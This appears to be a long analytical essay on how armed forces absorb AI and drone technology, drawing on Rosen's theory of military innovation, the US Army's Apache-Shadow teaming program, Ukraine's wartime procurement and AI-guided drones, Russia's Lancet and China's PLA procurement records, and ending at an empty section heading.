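Stephen Rosen doubted that politicians could do much to change a military, because they cannot create careers for a new kind of officer. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that peacetime change begins when respected senior officers decide that war is changing. They then create a promotion path for younger officers who practice the new way of fighting. The change is complete once those officers reach high command, which can take a generation.

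The US Navy's aviators are his best-known example. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, became the first head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. He kept fliers in the Navy's normal line of promotion instead of letting them become a separate corps. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so a young pilot could hope to command one of the Navy's largest ships. The law also gave older officers a reason to learn to fly. Ernest King did so in 1927, at 48, and William Halsey in 1935, at 52. Both later commanded carriers, and in the Second World War King ran the Navy while Halsey led carrier forces in the Pacific.

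Rosen's theory, unlike adoption-capacity theory, gives a rough number of years. About two decades passed between the founding of Moffett's bureau and the carrier battles of 1942. If officers who specialize in AI took as long to rise, a force that began in 2026 would have them in charge in the 2040s. The careers of King and Halsey suggest that retraining officers who are already senior could be faster. Civilians also mattered more than Rosen allows. Congress passed the 1926 law, and a public campaign for an independent air force gave admirals a strong reason to treat their aviators well.

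The US Army handled aircraft and tanks less successfully. Hollenbeck (2026), who commanded an Army battalion, describes two opposite mistakes. The Army let its aviators grow into a nearly independent arm, and they came to believe that aircraft could win wars alone. Air and ground forces cooperated poorly throughout the Second World War. But the Army let the infantry and the cavalry each develop their own tanks, so nobody developed tanks for anything those branches didn't already do.

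The same choice has come up over drones. The Modern War Institute essay favors a separate Army branch for them, because an independent tank branch spared Germany much of the infighting seen in France. Hollenbeck prefers an experimental drone unit inside an ordinary division or corps, modeled on the 11th Air Assault Division, which tested helicopter warfare before going to Vietnam. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted for a Drone Corps, but the Army's chief of staff opposed it and the final law left it out. The naval example slightly supports Hollenbeck's approach, because the aviators got their careers without leaving the fleet. But an experimental unit doesn't by itself give its officers a career, and they may return to their old branches at a disadvantage.

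### Change from below

Adam Grissom, who reviewed this research in 2006, noticed that all the leading theories traced change to generals, admirals or politicians. But in some cases, fighting units had changed their methods first. Germany designed its 88-millimeter gun to shoot down aircraft, but German gunners used it against tanks during the Spanish Civil War. The army dismissed the gun for this purpose in its 1937 review of anti-tank weapons, but units kept using it that way, and it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

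Tactical innovation starts when troops use what they have to solve a problem that headquarters did not foresee. It can be quick because nobody has to wait for a budget or a manual, but it can also disappear when the unit goes home unless someone senior turns it into doctrine. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) says that most official effort still goes into service-wide innovation.

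### The Apache and the Shadow

In 2006 the US Army's 25th Combat Aviation Brigade went to Iraq, where it paired Task Force ODIN's drones with the 82nd Airborne Division's Apache attack helicopters to hunt roadside bombs and wanted insurgents. In *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade*, Steckler (2026) describes what followed, drawing on interviews and his own service in a unit that later tried to combine the two aircraft.

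The brigade's commander, Colonel A.T. Ball, counted a mission as a success if it killed the enemy without American casualties. He said the success rate rose from 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone to as high as 95 percent when they worked together. These are his own figures, and the teamed missions may have differed in other ways. But Captain Jamie LaValley, who flew Apaches there, also thought he was seeing the future of warfare. The brigade used armed and unarmed drones, upgraded their hardware and software during the deployment, and fitted some to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach.

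Ball passed his lessons to Army leaders, who did little with them. He thought people had interests in keeping things as they were. The Army took up teaming again in 2014, this time because it was retiring the Kiowa Warrior, a small scout helicopter, and needed something else to scout for the Apaches. It chose the RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed surveillance drone, and put Shadows and Apaches under the same battalion-level command. The Shadow was familiar, available and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle. In Iraq, the task force had used an earlier version of the Shadow only in a limited role.

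The Shadow was hard to operate alongside the Apache. Apache crews could take off almost immediately, but the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. It needed a proper runway, which soldiers sometimes had to build. It was also noisy, while the squadrons trained to move undetected. Badly positioned antennas weakened its link to the helicopter, and Apache pilots already had plenty to monitor in the cockpit.

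The crews were also unequal. Experienced warrant officers flew the Apaches under officers with flight training. Enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay operated the Shadows, under leaders who did not need to have flown drones. The Army trained the Apache crews in Alabama and the Shadow crews in Arizona. When a Shadow crashed, the unit investigated almost as thoroughly as it would have for a crewed helicopter, so crews had good reason not to push the drone to its limits.

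Some squadrons going to the Middle East left their Shadows at home. One company commander told Steckler that more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft were already there. The infantry had valued the same drone as a source of intelligence, but the Army had given the squadrons' Shadows a job they could not do.

The program nonetheless continued. When officers questioned it, their superiors blamed its problems on poor leadership or lack of effort. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, largely for its work on teaming. The squadron had been the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but it had arranged the training around the Shadow's limits. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program, the Army still published papers praising the pairing. The program ended in 2025, after more than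 a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Army thus made two opposite mistakes. It neglected a method that had worked in Iraq because drones did not fit its established, pilot-first view of aviation. Then it adopted a poor version of the method and kept using it long after the units could see it was failing. Both mistakes happened because Army officers get ahead by carrying out their superiors' decisions and reporting success, which discourages unrequested ideas and bad news. An order from the top to adopt AI faster would correct only the first mistake and could make the second worse.

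Steckler was inside the program and is openly angry about it, and the officials who ran it might describe it differently. The idea of teaming has outlasted the Shadow. In late 2024, Apache pilots from Fort Carson practiced with Gray Eagle drones in war games in Louisiana (AviationPros, *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*, 2024).

### Trust at the point of use

An unnamed US Navy officer told Steckler that during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler takes this as an example of what happens when AI arrives without doctrine or training. One account cannot establish how often captains do this, but it does show that the final decision about a new system can rest with someone who had no part in buying it, much as captains once decided how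 far to use their ships' radios.

The captain may well have been right. Suppose a ship's existing software defeats 95 percent of incoming missiles and the update would raise this to 97 percent, unless it contains a hidden fault, in which case the figure drops to 50 percent. If p is the chance of such a fault, then

expected percentage defeated = 97 − 47p

The update is worth installing only if this exceeds 95, which requires p to be below about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but a captain who has seen no trial of the update on a similar ship has little reason to believe the risk is that low. Waiting until the ship leaves the combat zone may delay the update by only a few weeks. The answer changes if the enemy has just introduced a missile that the old software cannot handle. Trials and training before deployment could lower p, or at least give the captain reason to believe it is small.

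Users also have reason to doubt developers' demonstrations. The best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. In one trial, US marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The soldiers in Iraq had more reason to trust their drones because they altered them themselves and saw the results on the next mission. The Army's 25th Infantry Division now has a 13-person unit that builds and tests its own drones, which may give its soldiers some of the same experience.

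Even when a military trusts a weapon, its operators have to wait for permission to fire. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The rules a commander sets can slow an attack about twelvefold even when the equipment stays the same. The United States does not yet have rules of engagement that answer some basic questions about autonomous weapons, such as whether one can act in self-defense.

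### Training times and technical staff

An American soldier needs at least a year of schooling to fly one of the Army's larger drones on real missions, and considerably longer to take charge of one. Training on small drones is shorter. The Marine Corps has six courses of two to 15 days, and the Army's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course lasts three weeks. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, so graduates of these short courses may be able to fly a drone but not yet be ready to use it in combat.

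The number of soldiers trained is a more obvious problem than the length of the course. The Army course runs six times a year, and Steckler found that one class in August 2025 had 28 soldiers. At that size, the course would train 168 soldiers a year and take about 60 years to train 10,000. The Army could add classes, or have graduates teach their own units, much faster than it could build a shipyard. But it wants to acquire drones by the hundreds of thousands, and it lacks enough ranges where many of them can fly, crash and face jamming at once. If factories deliver the drones before the instructors and ranges are ready, training will limit how fast the Army can use them.

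Technical staff are scarcer still. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It* cites an entry-level Pentagon data-science job that paid $55,000 and a private recruiter whose company pays software engineers more than the law allows even the most senior civil servants to earn. Hiring is slow, and the Pentagon does not track across the services who has AI skills or why they leave. It often fills AI posts when money becomes available, whether or not the candidate's skills match.

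If Rosen is right, the careers of those who stay are a bad sign. Navy personnel told researchers in 2021 that people who spent time on AI instead of traditional jobs became "unpromotable". That evidence is anecdotal, but graduates of the Army's AI scholar program have also done worse in promotions than the Army as a whole. Naval aviators had the opposite experience after 1926. The Army has since created career paths for AI officers and robotics technicians, but the officers need graduate degrees and the technicians will not serve below brigade level, so most small units will have neither. Programs that commission outside technologists directly have added fewer than 50 people a year.

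The Army is cutting 6,500 aviation jobs over two years, and many of the people losing them would suit drone units because they know how to manage crowded airspace and make quick tactical decisions. Steckler suggests paying them to transfer, much as a 48-year-old captain was once taught to fly.

### Innovations that weaken an army

Most research on military change assumes that innovation helps. Rosen looked for clear cases of harmful innovation in the US military and found none. A political scientist at the US Naval War College, Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that such cases exist and that scholars have mostly failed to look for them. A new way of fighting usually takes people and money from an old one, so

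change in fighting power = power the new method adds − power lost with the old one

The result can be negative even if the new method has some value.

Kuo expects innovation to weaken a service when its commitments grow while its resources shrink, a combination he calls a "wicked mismatch". A service facing only one of these pressures can still rely on some of its old methods and test new ones gradually. When it faces both, officers fear that they cannot do their job at all, so they become receptive to radical proposals, read the limited evidence too generously and rush the trials. They also give up older capabilities to fund the new one before anyone knows whether it works. In war, the new method falls short, the old skills have decayed, and the enemy exploits the weakness. The service eventually returns to its older methods.

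His main case is British armor. Between the wars Britain built brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with hardly any infantry or artillery support. They did badly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, where tanks alone could do little against concealed anti-tank guns, including the 88-millimeter guns that German headquarters had once dismissed. The German army changed less than its reputation suggests. Most of it still moved on foot, by horse and by rail, and its panzer divisions used engines and radios to speed up the combined-arms tactics of 1918.

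Kuo's argument is a good corrective, but it rests heavily on one army. He treats the German case only as an illustration, and his theory does not predict that innovation under milder pressure will turn out well. Britain also had other troubles in the desert, such as unreliable tanks and the diversion of troops to Greece in 1941. His broader advice holds up without the full theory. Kuo (2022) concludes in his dissertation that innovation is not a reliable measure of military power and that the capabilities an army loses may matter as much as those it gains.

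### Telling caution from resistance before a war

The interwar British army favored mechanization and, if anything, trusted tanks too much, but historians did not notice this until the 1980s. Until then, most people accepted the military writer Basil Liddell Hart's claim that conservative generals had suppressed a few farsighted tank enthusiasts. Posen and Kier both described the British army as one that failed to innovate, so the later finding weakens part of the evidence for their theories. Scholars with access to the archives misread the case for forty years, so an outsider in 1938 had little chance of being certain which mistake the army was making.

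What objectors ask for can help show whether they doubt the technology or want to protect their branch. Officers who doubt the technology can usually name a test that would settle the matter, such as whether a drone still finds its target under jamming. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who then led the Army's aviation center, gave a different reason for not buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." He was also defending a tight budget, and the Army already had thousands of drones, but a better drone would not answer an objection about what the branch would lose.

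Outsiders can also check for Kuo's warning signs, since budgets and alliance commitments are largely public. American defense appropriations reached about $1 trillion in 2026, the highest on record, so the US military as a whole is not short of money in the way his theory requires, though a single branch may be. Outsiders can also look at the order of events. The Army retired its Kiowa scouts before it had shown that the Shadow could replace them, and the Shadow did not fill the gap they left.

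Successful exercises are a less reliable guide to war than they appear. In 1937 a fully equipped panzer division beat a traditional infantry division in Mecklenburg, and the result was a fair guide to the fighting in 1940. In 2021 a team of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones passed the Army's highest gunnery standard, but that result was misleading. The two exercises differed in how freely conditions and opponents could disrupt them. Armies seldom publish that information, so an outsider who knew only that both exercises had succeeded could not have told which result to trust.

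The Army's current plans for its helicopters are hard to judge for the same reason. It is cutting half of the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade while adding drones, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack*. Yet Clair Gill, the general in charge of Army aviation, said in October 2025 that everything the Army was flying would stay in service for a long time. The cuts could be an overdue reform or a gamble on unproven drones, and Gill could be protecting pilots or preserving a capability the Army still needs. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of when Apache units close and when drones first do the same work against an opponent free to jam them.

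## Absorption in Ukraine, Russia and China

The US lead in fielded military AI depends on the difference between its absorption time and a rival's, so the United States could take years to absorb the technology and still be ahead if China took just as long. No country publishes its absorption time. Ukraine comes closest, because its officials, soldiers and companies have described their system to researchers step by step. Russia releases videos of successful strikes. For China, the best public evidence is a large collection of notices about what its army wants to buy.

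### How Ukraine shortened its approvals

Until Russia first invaded in 2014, a single state-owned conglomerate made almost all of Ukraine's conventional weapons. In CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, compares how Ukraine bought weapons before and after the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

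| Stage | Before the 2022 invasion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

Together, the stages took roughly 7 to 28 years before the invasion and about six months to two and a half years after it. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the reforms. The old figures include research projects that officials described as little more than a means of corruption. Much of the new equipment consists of drones built from commercial parts, so Ukraine got faster partly by choosing things that are quicker to make.

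Approval is different because the government changed the rules for it. A new weapon used to need factory tests, state trials before a military commission, cataloging under NATO's numbering system and an approval for operation. During the war, a new system needs only that final approval. The maker submits five documents covering the system's purpose, design, specifications and test results, and a defense ministry commission reviews them. The process is simpler still for drones and jamming equipment, because the General Staff's directorate for uncrewed systems runs the tests and issues the approval itself. In 2024 the government cut the official time limit from 20 days to 10. Approvals can still take three months, but for drones and jamming equipment the whole process often takes two weeks.

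These approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full process once the fighting stops. Ukraine has therefore postponed much of its testing. The delay does little harm for a drone that a unit will use up next week, but an army that buys equipment to store for ten years would benefit less from the same rule.

In December 2024 the government also set aside $650 million to transfer directly to front-line units over 11 months so that they could buy drones. A unit's commander can approve a list of needed items without waiting for the annual plan. Drone makers can collect up to 70 percent of a contract's value in advance. Ukraine now has about 500 defense companies, most of them founded since the invasion. But officials buy most weapons by negotiation instead of open auction, which makes favoritism harder to detect.

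### How units report back to makers

In July 2022, two volunteer software engineers were supporting a Ukrainian army unit with a program that found camouflaged targets. According to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be*, they worked directly with the soldiers, revised the program in response to comments and had it in use within weeks. Because the soldiers could tell the engineers what they needed, nobody had to write a requirement and send it up to a headquarters.

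The government has since built institutions around this way of working. Brave1, an organization led by the digital ministry, runs challenges and hackathons where companies learn what units need. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* describes encrypted digital tools that have replaced paperwork and put units in direct contact with drone developers. Some engineers work near the front and alter a product while soldiers are using it. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* explains that a purchase under the wartime system begins a continuing cycle of reports, redesign and redelivery.

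Without such a cycle, the American company Skydio took a couple of years to correct a weakness in its X2 drone. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies because Skydio had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. Russian jammers cut the drone's links, as Skydio's staff had warned they would. The company made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used the lessons in a new drone, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

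AI software needs this feedback even more than radios do, because the enemy changes the images the software must interpret. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on recent footage. They prefer small models that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly with little data.

### What AI guidance did to hit rates

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target through a video link. The link often fails on the final approach because jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 meters around valuable targets. With terminal guidance, software flies this last stretch. Once the target is in view, the pilot selects it, and the software follows its image even if the link is lost. In combat, the software can lock on from about a kilometer away, well outside the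 jammer's range.

Estimates of the effect differ mainly in their starting points. They come from the study of Ukrainian purchasing, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the ChinaTalk interview with Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, and Kirichenko (2025) in the US Army War College's online journal.

| Source | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it |
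|---|---|---|
| CSIS on purchasing | About 20% | Up to 70% |
| CSIS on autonomy | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| ChinaTalk, average pilots | 15–20% | Over 80% |
| ChinaTalk, elite units | Up to 70–75% | Over 80% |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% |

The lower starting figures are for ordinary pilots. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent, which matches Kirichenko's starting point. AI guidance therefore seems to raise ordinary pilots to about the level of the best, but to help the best rather little.

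The gain is easier to picture as drones used per hit:

drones needed per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

A unit needs six to seven drones for each hit at a 15 percent hit rate, and one or two at 75 percent. The number barely changes for an elite pilot who goes from 75 to 80 percent.

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and the sources may rely on interviews with some of the same operators and manufacturers. Units may also have saved the guided drones for better pilots or clearer targets. A "hit" is also loosely defined, since operators expect a guided drone to land within a reasonable radius of the target, not necessarily on a tank's weak point. "Three to four times" is therefore a rough figure, but the improvement is probably real, because it appears in every account and how the software defeats jamming is well understood.

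Guided drones also do little to raise an army's overall hit rate until it has a lot of them. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, out of nearly 2 million drones that year. If ordinary drones hit 15 percent of the time and guided ones 75 percent, the average for all of them would have been 15.3 percent. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military aimed to have AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Meeting that goal would have raised the average to at least 45 percent. In August 2026 Steckler found that many FPV drones included some AI but that most were still only as good as their pilots.

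### Why Ukraine still needs so many pilots

Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone operators in 2025 and kept recruiting, even though soldiers can learn to use terminal guidance in 30 minutes to a day. Terminal guidance covers only the last part of the flight. Somebody still has to launch the drone, fly it through wind and jamming, find a target and judge whether it is a decoy or a wreck. Learning all that takes a Ukrainian pilot about three months.

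Full autonomy would remove most of this work, but it does not exist yet. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds that no army has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it on its own, although Russia's V2U comes closest. When Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, people operated all the machines remotely.

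The defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that some senior Ukrainian leaders also resisted early FPV drones, and later drones guided through a fiber-optic cable, because both seemed crude. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame these doubts. Fiber-optic drones gave units a way to defeat jamming without AI, because they have no radio link to jam.

Having more drones also created problems that better software in each drone does not solve. Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones, because hundreds of systems share the same airspace and frequencies. Engineers need hours to fit new AI software to drones hand-built by different workshops.

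Ukraine was much slower with complex equipment. It could approve a drone in two weeks but needed well over a year to absorb the F-16, a fighter that other air forces had flown for decades. The United States agreed to the transfer of F-16s in May 2023, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently, and there were crashes linked to pilot error. Allied decisions account for some of the delay, but emergency rules could not have made the training short.

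### Russia's Lancet and the trouble with strike counts

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a small flying bomb that can circle while its operator looks for a target. It costs about $30,000 to $35,000, and Russia uses it against artillery, radars and air-defense launchers that often cost millions. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) uses the Lancet as its main example of how an army learns by fighting. Open-source trackers had recorded roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit their targets.

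Ruzic gives a plausible account of how the weapon improved. Operators report a problem to the manufacturer, ZALA, and its engineers change the next production run without formal certification. The changes have included better antennas for longer range, stronger warheads and clearer video. An export version that ZALA showed in Dubai in 2025 could fly for 50 minutes, twice as long as before. Russia made these improvements under sanctions, partly with smuggled American Nvidia modules for the targeting software.

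The strike data give only a single average for the whole period, which is not enough to tell how much more effective the Lancet became. Measuring that would require monthly hit rates against similar targets and a record of the nets, decoys and jammers that Ukraine was adding at the same time. Without that record, a stable hit rate could mean that the upgrades did nothing or that they kept pace with better defenses.

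The average itself is probably too high. Trackers of this kind depend heavily on videos that the Russian side releases, and a unit has more reason to publish a hit than a miss. Suppose half of all Lancets hit, and that units release video of 90 percent of the hits and 30 percent of the misses. Then

apparent hit rate = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent

These release rates are invented, but they show how a weapon that works half the time could produce a figure close to Russia's. Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying how often the weapon fails.

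His claim about speed has a similar weakness. He writes that ZALA responds to operators within weeks, but also puts adversaries' adaptation cycles at six to 18 months. Both could be true if a new antenna takes weeks and a new version takes months. Either would be much faster than the 12-year average for major American programs, but that average includes development, whereas the Lancet was already flying when the full-scale war started.

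Ruzic argues that scarcity forced Russia to favor cheap weapons and quick changes. But Russia and Ukraine both ended up repairing and revising drones in direct contact with the front despite having very different governments, and the most obvious thing they share is the war.

### What China's army is trying to buy

Chinese leaders describe the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three stages: mechanization, which meant adding modern machinery; "informatization", which added networks and data; and "intelligentization", which adds AI and other emerging technologies. The PLA expects to win by finding and striking the points that hold an enemy's forces together, such as sensors, communications and command posts. AI is supposed to find those points faster and help commanders decide what to do about them. This doctrine gives AI a clear role, but it shows only how the PLA intends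 to fight, since armies can publish a doctrine long before their units can carry it out.

China's defense conglomerates have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA looks to civilian companies through a policy called military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defense factories to make civilian goods. Fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to his defense policy, also aims to bring civilian technology and competition into the military. By October 2021 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had found that the policy was helping the PLA buy off-the-shelf products from private firms.

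The fullest evidence on who sells AI to the PLA comes from the 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 mentioned earlier. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) identified 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010.

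| Type of repeat supplier | Value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Civilian firms are the most numerous suppliers and won the most contracts, 764, but state-owned companies received about 63 percent of the money. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. iFlytek Digital, which sells speech and translation software, was the only firm without declared state ownership to win 20 or more. McFaul and colleagues warn that many of the apparently private firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

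The contracts with a published value totaled only $535.5 million over two years, about twice what a former Pentagon official gave as one year's budget for Project Maven. The data leave out classified contracts, so China may not spend less than the United States on military AI. The notices mostly cover small purchases and may omit the most important programs.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to track ships and submarines, fuse data from many sensors, predict political unrest and control more than 80 aircraft at once over 200 miles. Many requests required delivery within three to six months. Together with the small budgets, this suggests that the PLA is running many cheap trials and expects some to fail. The PLA also asks for existing products. Emerging Technology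 Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* lists commercial language models, DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs.

### Whether China absorbs AI faster

Ruzic thinks China's institutions are designed to adopt AI quickly. Civilian AI reaches the PLA through established channels that don't depend on a crisis. Central bodies can set technical standards for civilian and military users together, whereas Western standards require long negotiations. Industrial policy continues whether or not a war is near. He cites a demonstration off Zhuhai in March 2026 in which uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted as a group. The short deadlines in the procurement notices fit both his argument and Horowitz's worry that China could be the faster adopter.

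Ruzic says he deduced his account of China from outside indicators because its institutions are too opaque to document. A demonstration at sea shows only that a system works on a chosen day. A Chinese contractor's three-month deadline can't be compared with the 18 months that new software may wait for permission to run on a Pentagon network, because the deadline ends at delivery, before the PLA has secured the product, connected it or taught anyone to use it. Probasco and colleagues say it is impossible to tell from the requests whether the PLA adopted anything that came of them.

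There are also reasons to expect the later steps to be slow. Since the mid-2010s, the PLA's own newspapers have published complaints about the "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of officers is one reason the PLA wants AI that supports decisions. Such software might help weak officers, but it might also hide their weakness until the software makes a mistake they have to notice. The complaints call for some caution, because the PLA may be exaggerating to push reform, and American officers also publish harsh criticism of their own services.

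The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so hardly any serving officer has seen one. It has lacked the combat feedback that changed Ukraine's drones, though it can study the war there from outside. The United States has fought far more often, but mostly against enemies who could not jam its drones, and Skydio's X2 showed how misleading that experience could be.

Purges have removed many of the people who would have to manage the change. The Communist Party expelled two former defense ministers in June 2024, one of whom, Li Shangfu, had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Officers who saw this may avoid any purchase that could fail. But corruption was a large part of why Ukraine's old system was so slow, so removing corrupt buyers could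 eventually speed up China's. Outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger.

Centralized command probably helps with some uses of AI and hinders others. Party committees and political officers share authority with commanders throughout the PLA, and major decisions tend to go up the chain of command. Software that gives a headquarters better information and tighter control suits this arrangement, so adoption-capacity theory would predict that the PLA will absorb it fairly easily. Ukraine's drone units depend on junior soldiers who choose equipment, complain to its makers and change tactics without asking permission, and a force that distrusts its officers will find this delegation harder to copy than the drones.

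Fusion has its own barriers. Many PLA requests accept bids only from firms that have operated for at least three years, which excludes new companies like those that transformed Ukraine's drone industry. The rule has exceptions or workarounds, since the PLA has requested models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. The PLA also seeks advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, which suggests that domestic chips do not meet all its needs. American export limits could therefore slow projects that need large computing centers, though a drone needs only a small module like the ones Russia has smuggled.

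China appears to order experiments quickly, but there is little public evidence about how quickly its units learn to fight with the results. With an American civilian lead of seven months, the PLA would need to absorb AI more than seven months faster than the US military to field it first, and the procurement record is too imprecise to show whether it does. More procurement records would not necessarily help, because the missing evidence is about units, such as how many operators they train, whether exercises let an opponent jam them, and whether they still use the same equipment a year later. The procurement record may also be shrinking, since the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online.

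### What war changes

War speeds up absorption by changing which risks people will accept. In peacetime, an official who approves a faulty drone may lose their career, but nobody in particular suffers if a drone is late. In Ukraine, delays lead to lost lives and territory. One soldier told Steckler that units did not worry about equipment that failed: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Units at the front also test equipment every day against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Through the fundraising campaigns United24 and Come Back Alive, civilians have paid for specific battlefield needs within days, without waiting for a budget.

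Being at war isn't enough to make a military absorb new technology quickly. Ukraine fought in its eastern Donbas region from 2014 to 2022, yet its weapons system kept its Soviet character. The military got only 13 percent of the new or upgraded equipment that the General Staff requested between 2014 and 2020. The system changed when the country's existence was threatened. Steckler thinks the United States would respond similarly, with a limited war leaving most of the barriers in place and a total war against an equal power lowering most of them. American forces greatly expanded their use of AI during the air war with Iran, but the system they used had taken nine years to build.

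Ruzic therefore thinks that other countries can copy parts of Ukraine's system but not the whole, because their publics would not tolerate such risks without the threat Ukraine faces. They can place engineers with the units that use their products, and they can learn from another country's war. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to test their weapons at the front, and German contractors now send software updates there in response to combat reports. The Pentagon can also buy from companies that already have wartime experience. In the first phase of its Drone Dominance competition, a fiber-optic drone from Ukraine's SkyFall and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The criteria included ease of use and speed of production. Buying such a drone would give the Pentagon the lessons built into its design, but American units would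 still have to learn the tactics.

Learning during a war takes time that the war may not provide:

time left to benefit = length of the war − time needed to adapt

Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in quantity in 2024, about two years after the full-scale invasion. It could hold out until then because it had territory to fall back on and allies who sent weapons. Ukraine's new procurement system still takes about six months, at its fastest, to get from a requirement to a delivery. A war over Taiwan might last years, but it might also be decided in weeks, before the first new order arrived. Steckler points out that using autonomous drones to full effect would require redesigning doctrine, units, training and supply, and warns that the next war may not leave time for that.

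In a six-week war, both sides would fight almost entirely with what they had absorbed beforehand. A country that planned to adapt after the fighting started would be relying on a long war. The main exception is software for machines already in service. Ukrainian developers have produced new functions and added them to existing drones within weeks. Such updates still require units that already have the drones, engineers who can reach them, and commanders who will allow an update during a battle.

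## The argument that absorption is the binding delay, tested against hardware

In a short war, a country fights with what its forces have already absorbed, so a civilian lead that opened up the year before may not help it. The Cipher Brief dismisses a lead of a few months on these grounds, and Ruzic describes the American gap in military AI as institutional, not technological. Their position amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

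1. A civilian lead produces military power only through forces that use it.
2. The hardware those forces need exists, or industry can build it within some time H.
3. Absorption takes longer than H.
4. So absorption sets the date when the lead becomes military power.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Absorption time includes both the paperwork that comes before building (S) and the preparation that can happen alongside it (P). Suppose S is 12 months, P is 18 and building (H) takes 24. Absorption takes 30 months, which is longer than H, so all three premises can be true. But the capability takes 12 + 24, or 36 months, because the hardware arrives after preparation is finished. Building the hardware six months faster would deliver the capability six months sooner, while faster training would make no difference. For absorption to be the binding delay, preparation alone has to take longer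 than building, which is a harder condition to meet.

### Power that needs no new units

A civilian lead in AI can be useful before any armed force has absorbed the technology. When the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to work on a protocol for AI safety practices, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief. If he was right, the lead gave the United States bargaining power that did not depend on equipping military units with AI. A lead can also help a small team of specialists break into foreign networks, and it can make the whole economy more productive.

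These cases weaken, to different degrees, the premise that power comes only through armed forces. Bargaining power depends on what the other side thinks the lead could do, so a government that expects American forces to need years to use it has less reason to make concessions. A richer economy can pay for more weapons, but the armed forces still have to absorb them. Cyber operations are the best exception because they need few people and no factories. A cyber team still needs legal authority and a way into the target, but it could plausibly put a better model to use within weeks.

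### Steckler's eight barriers, and which a war would remove

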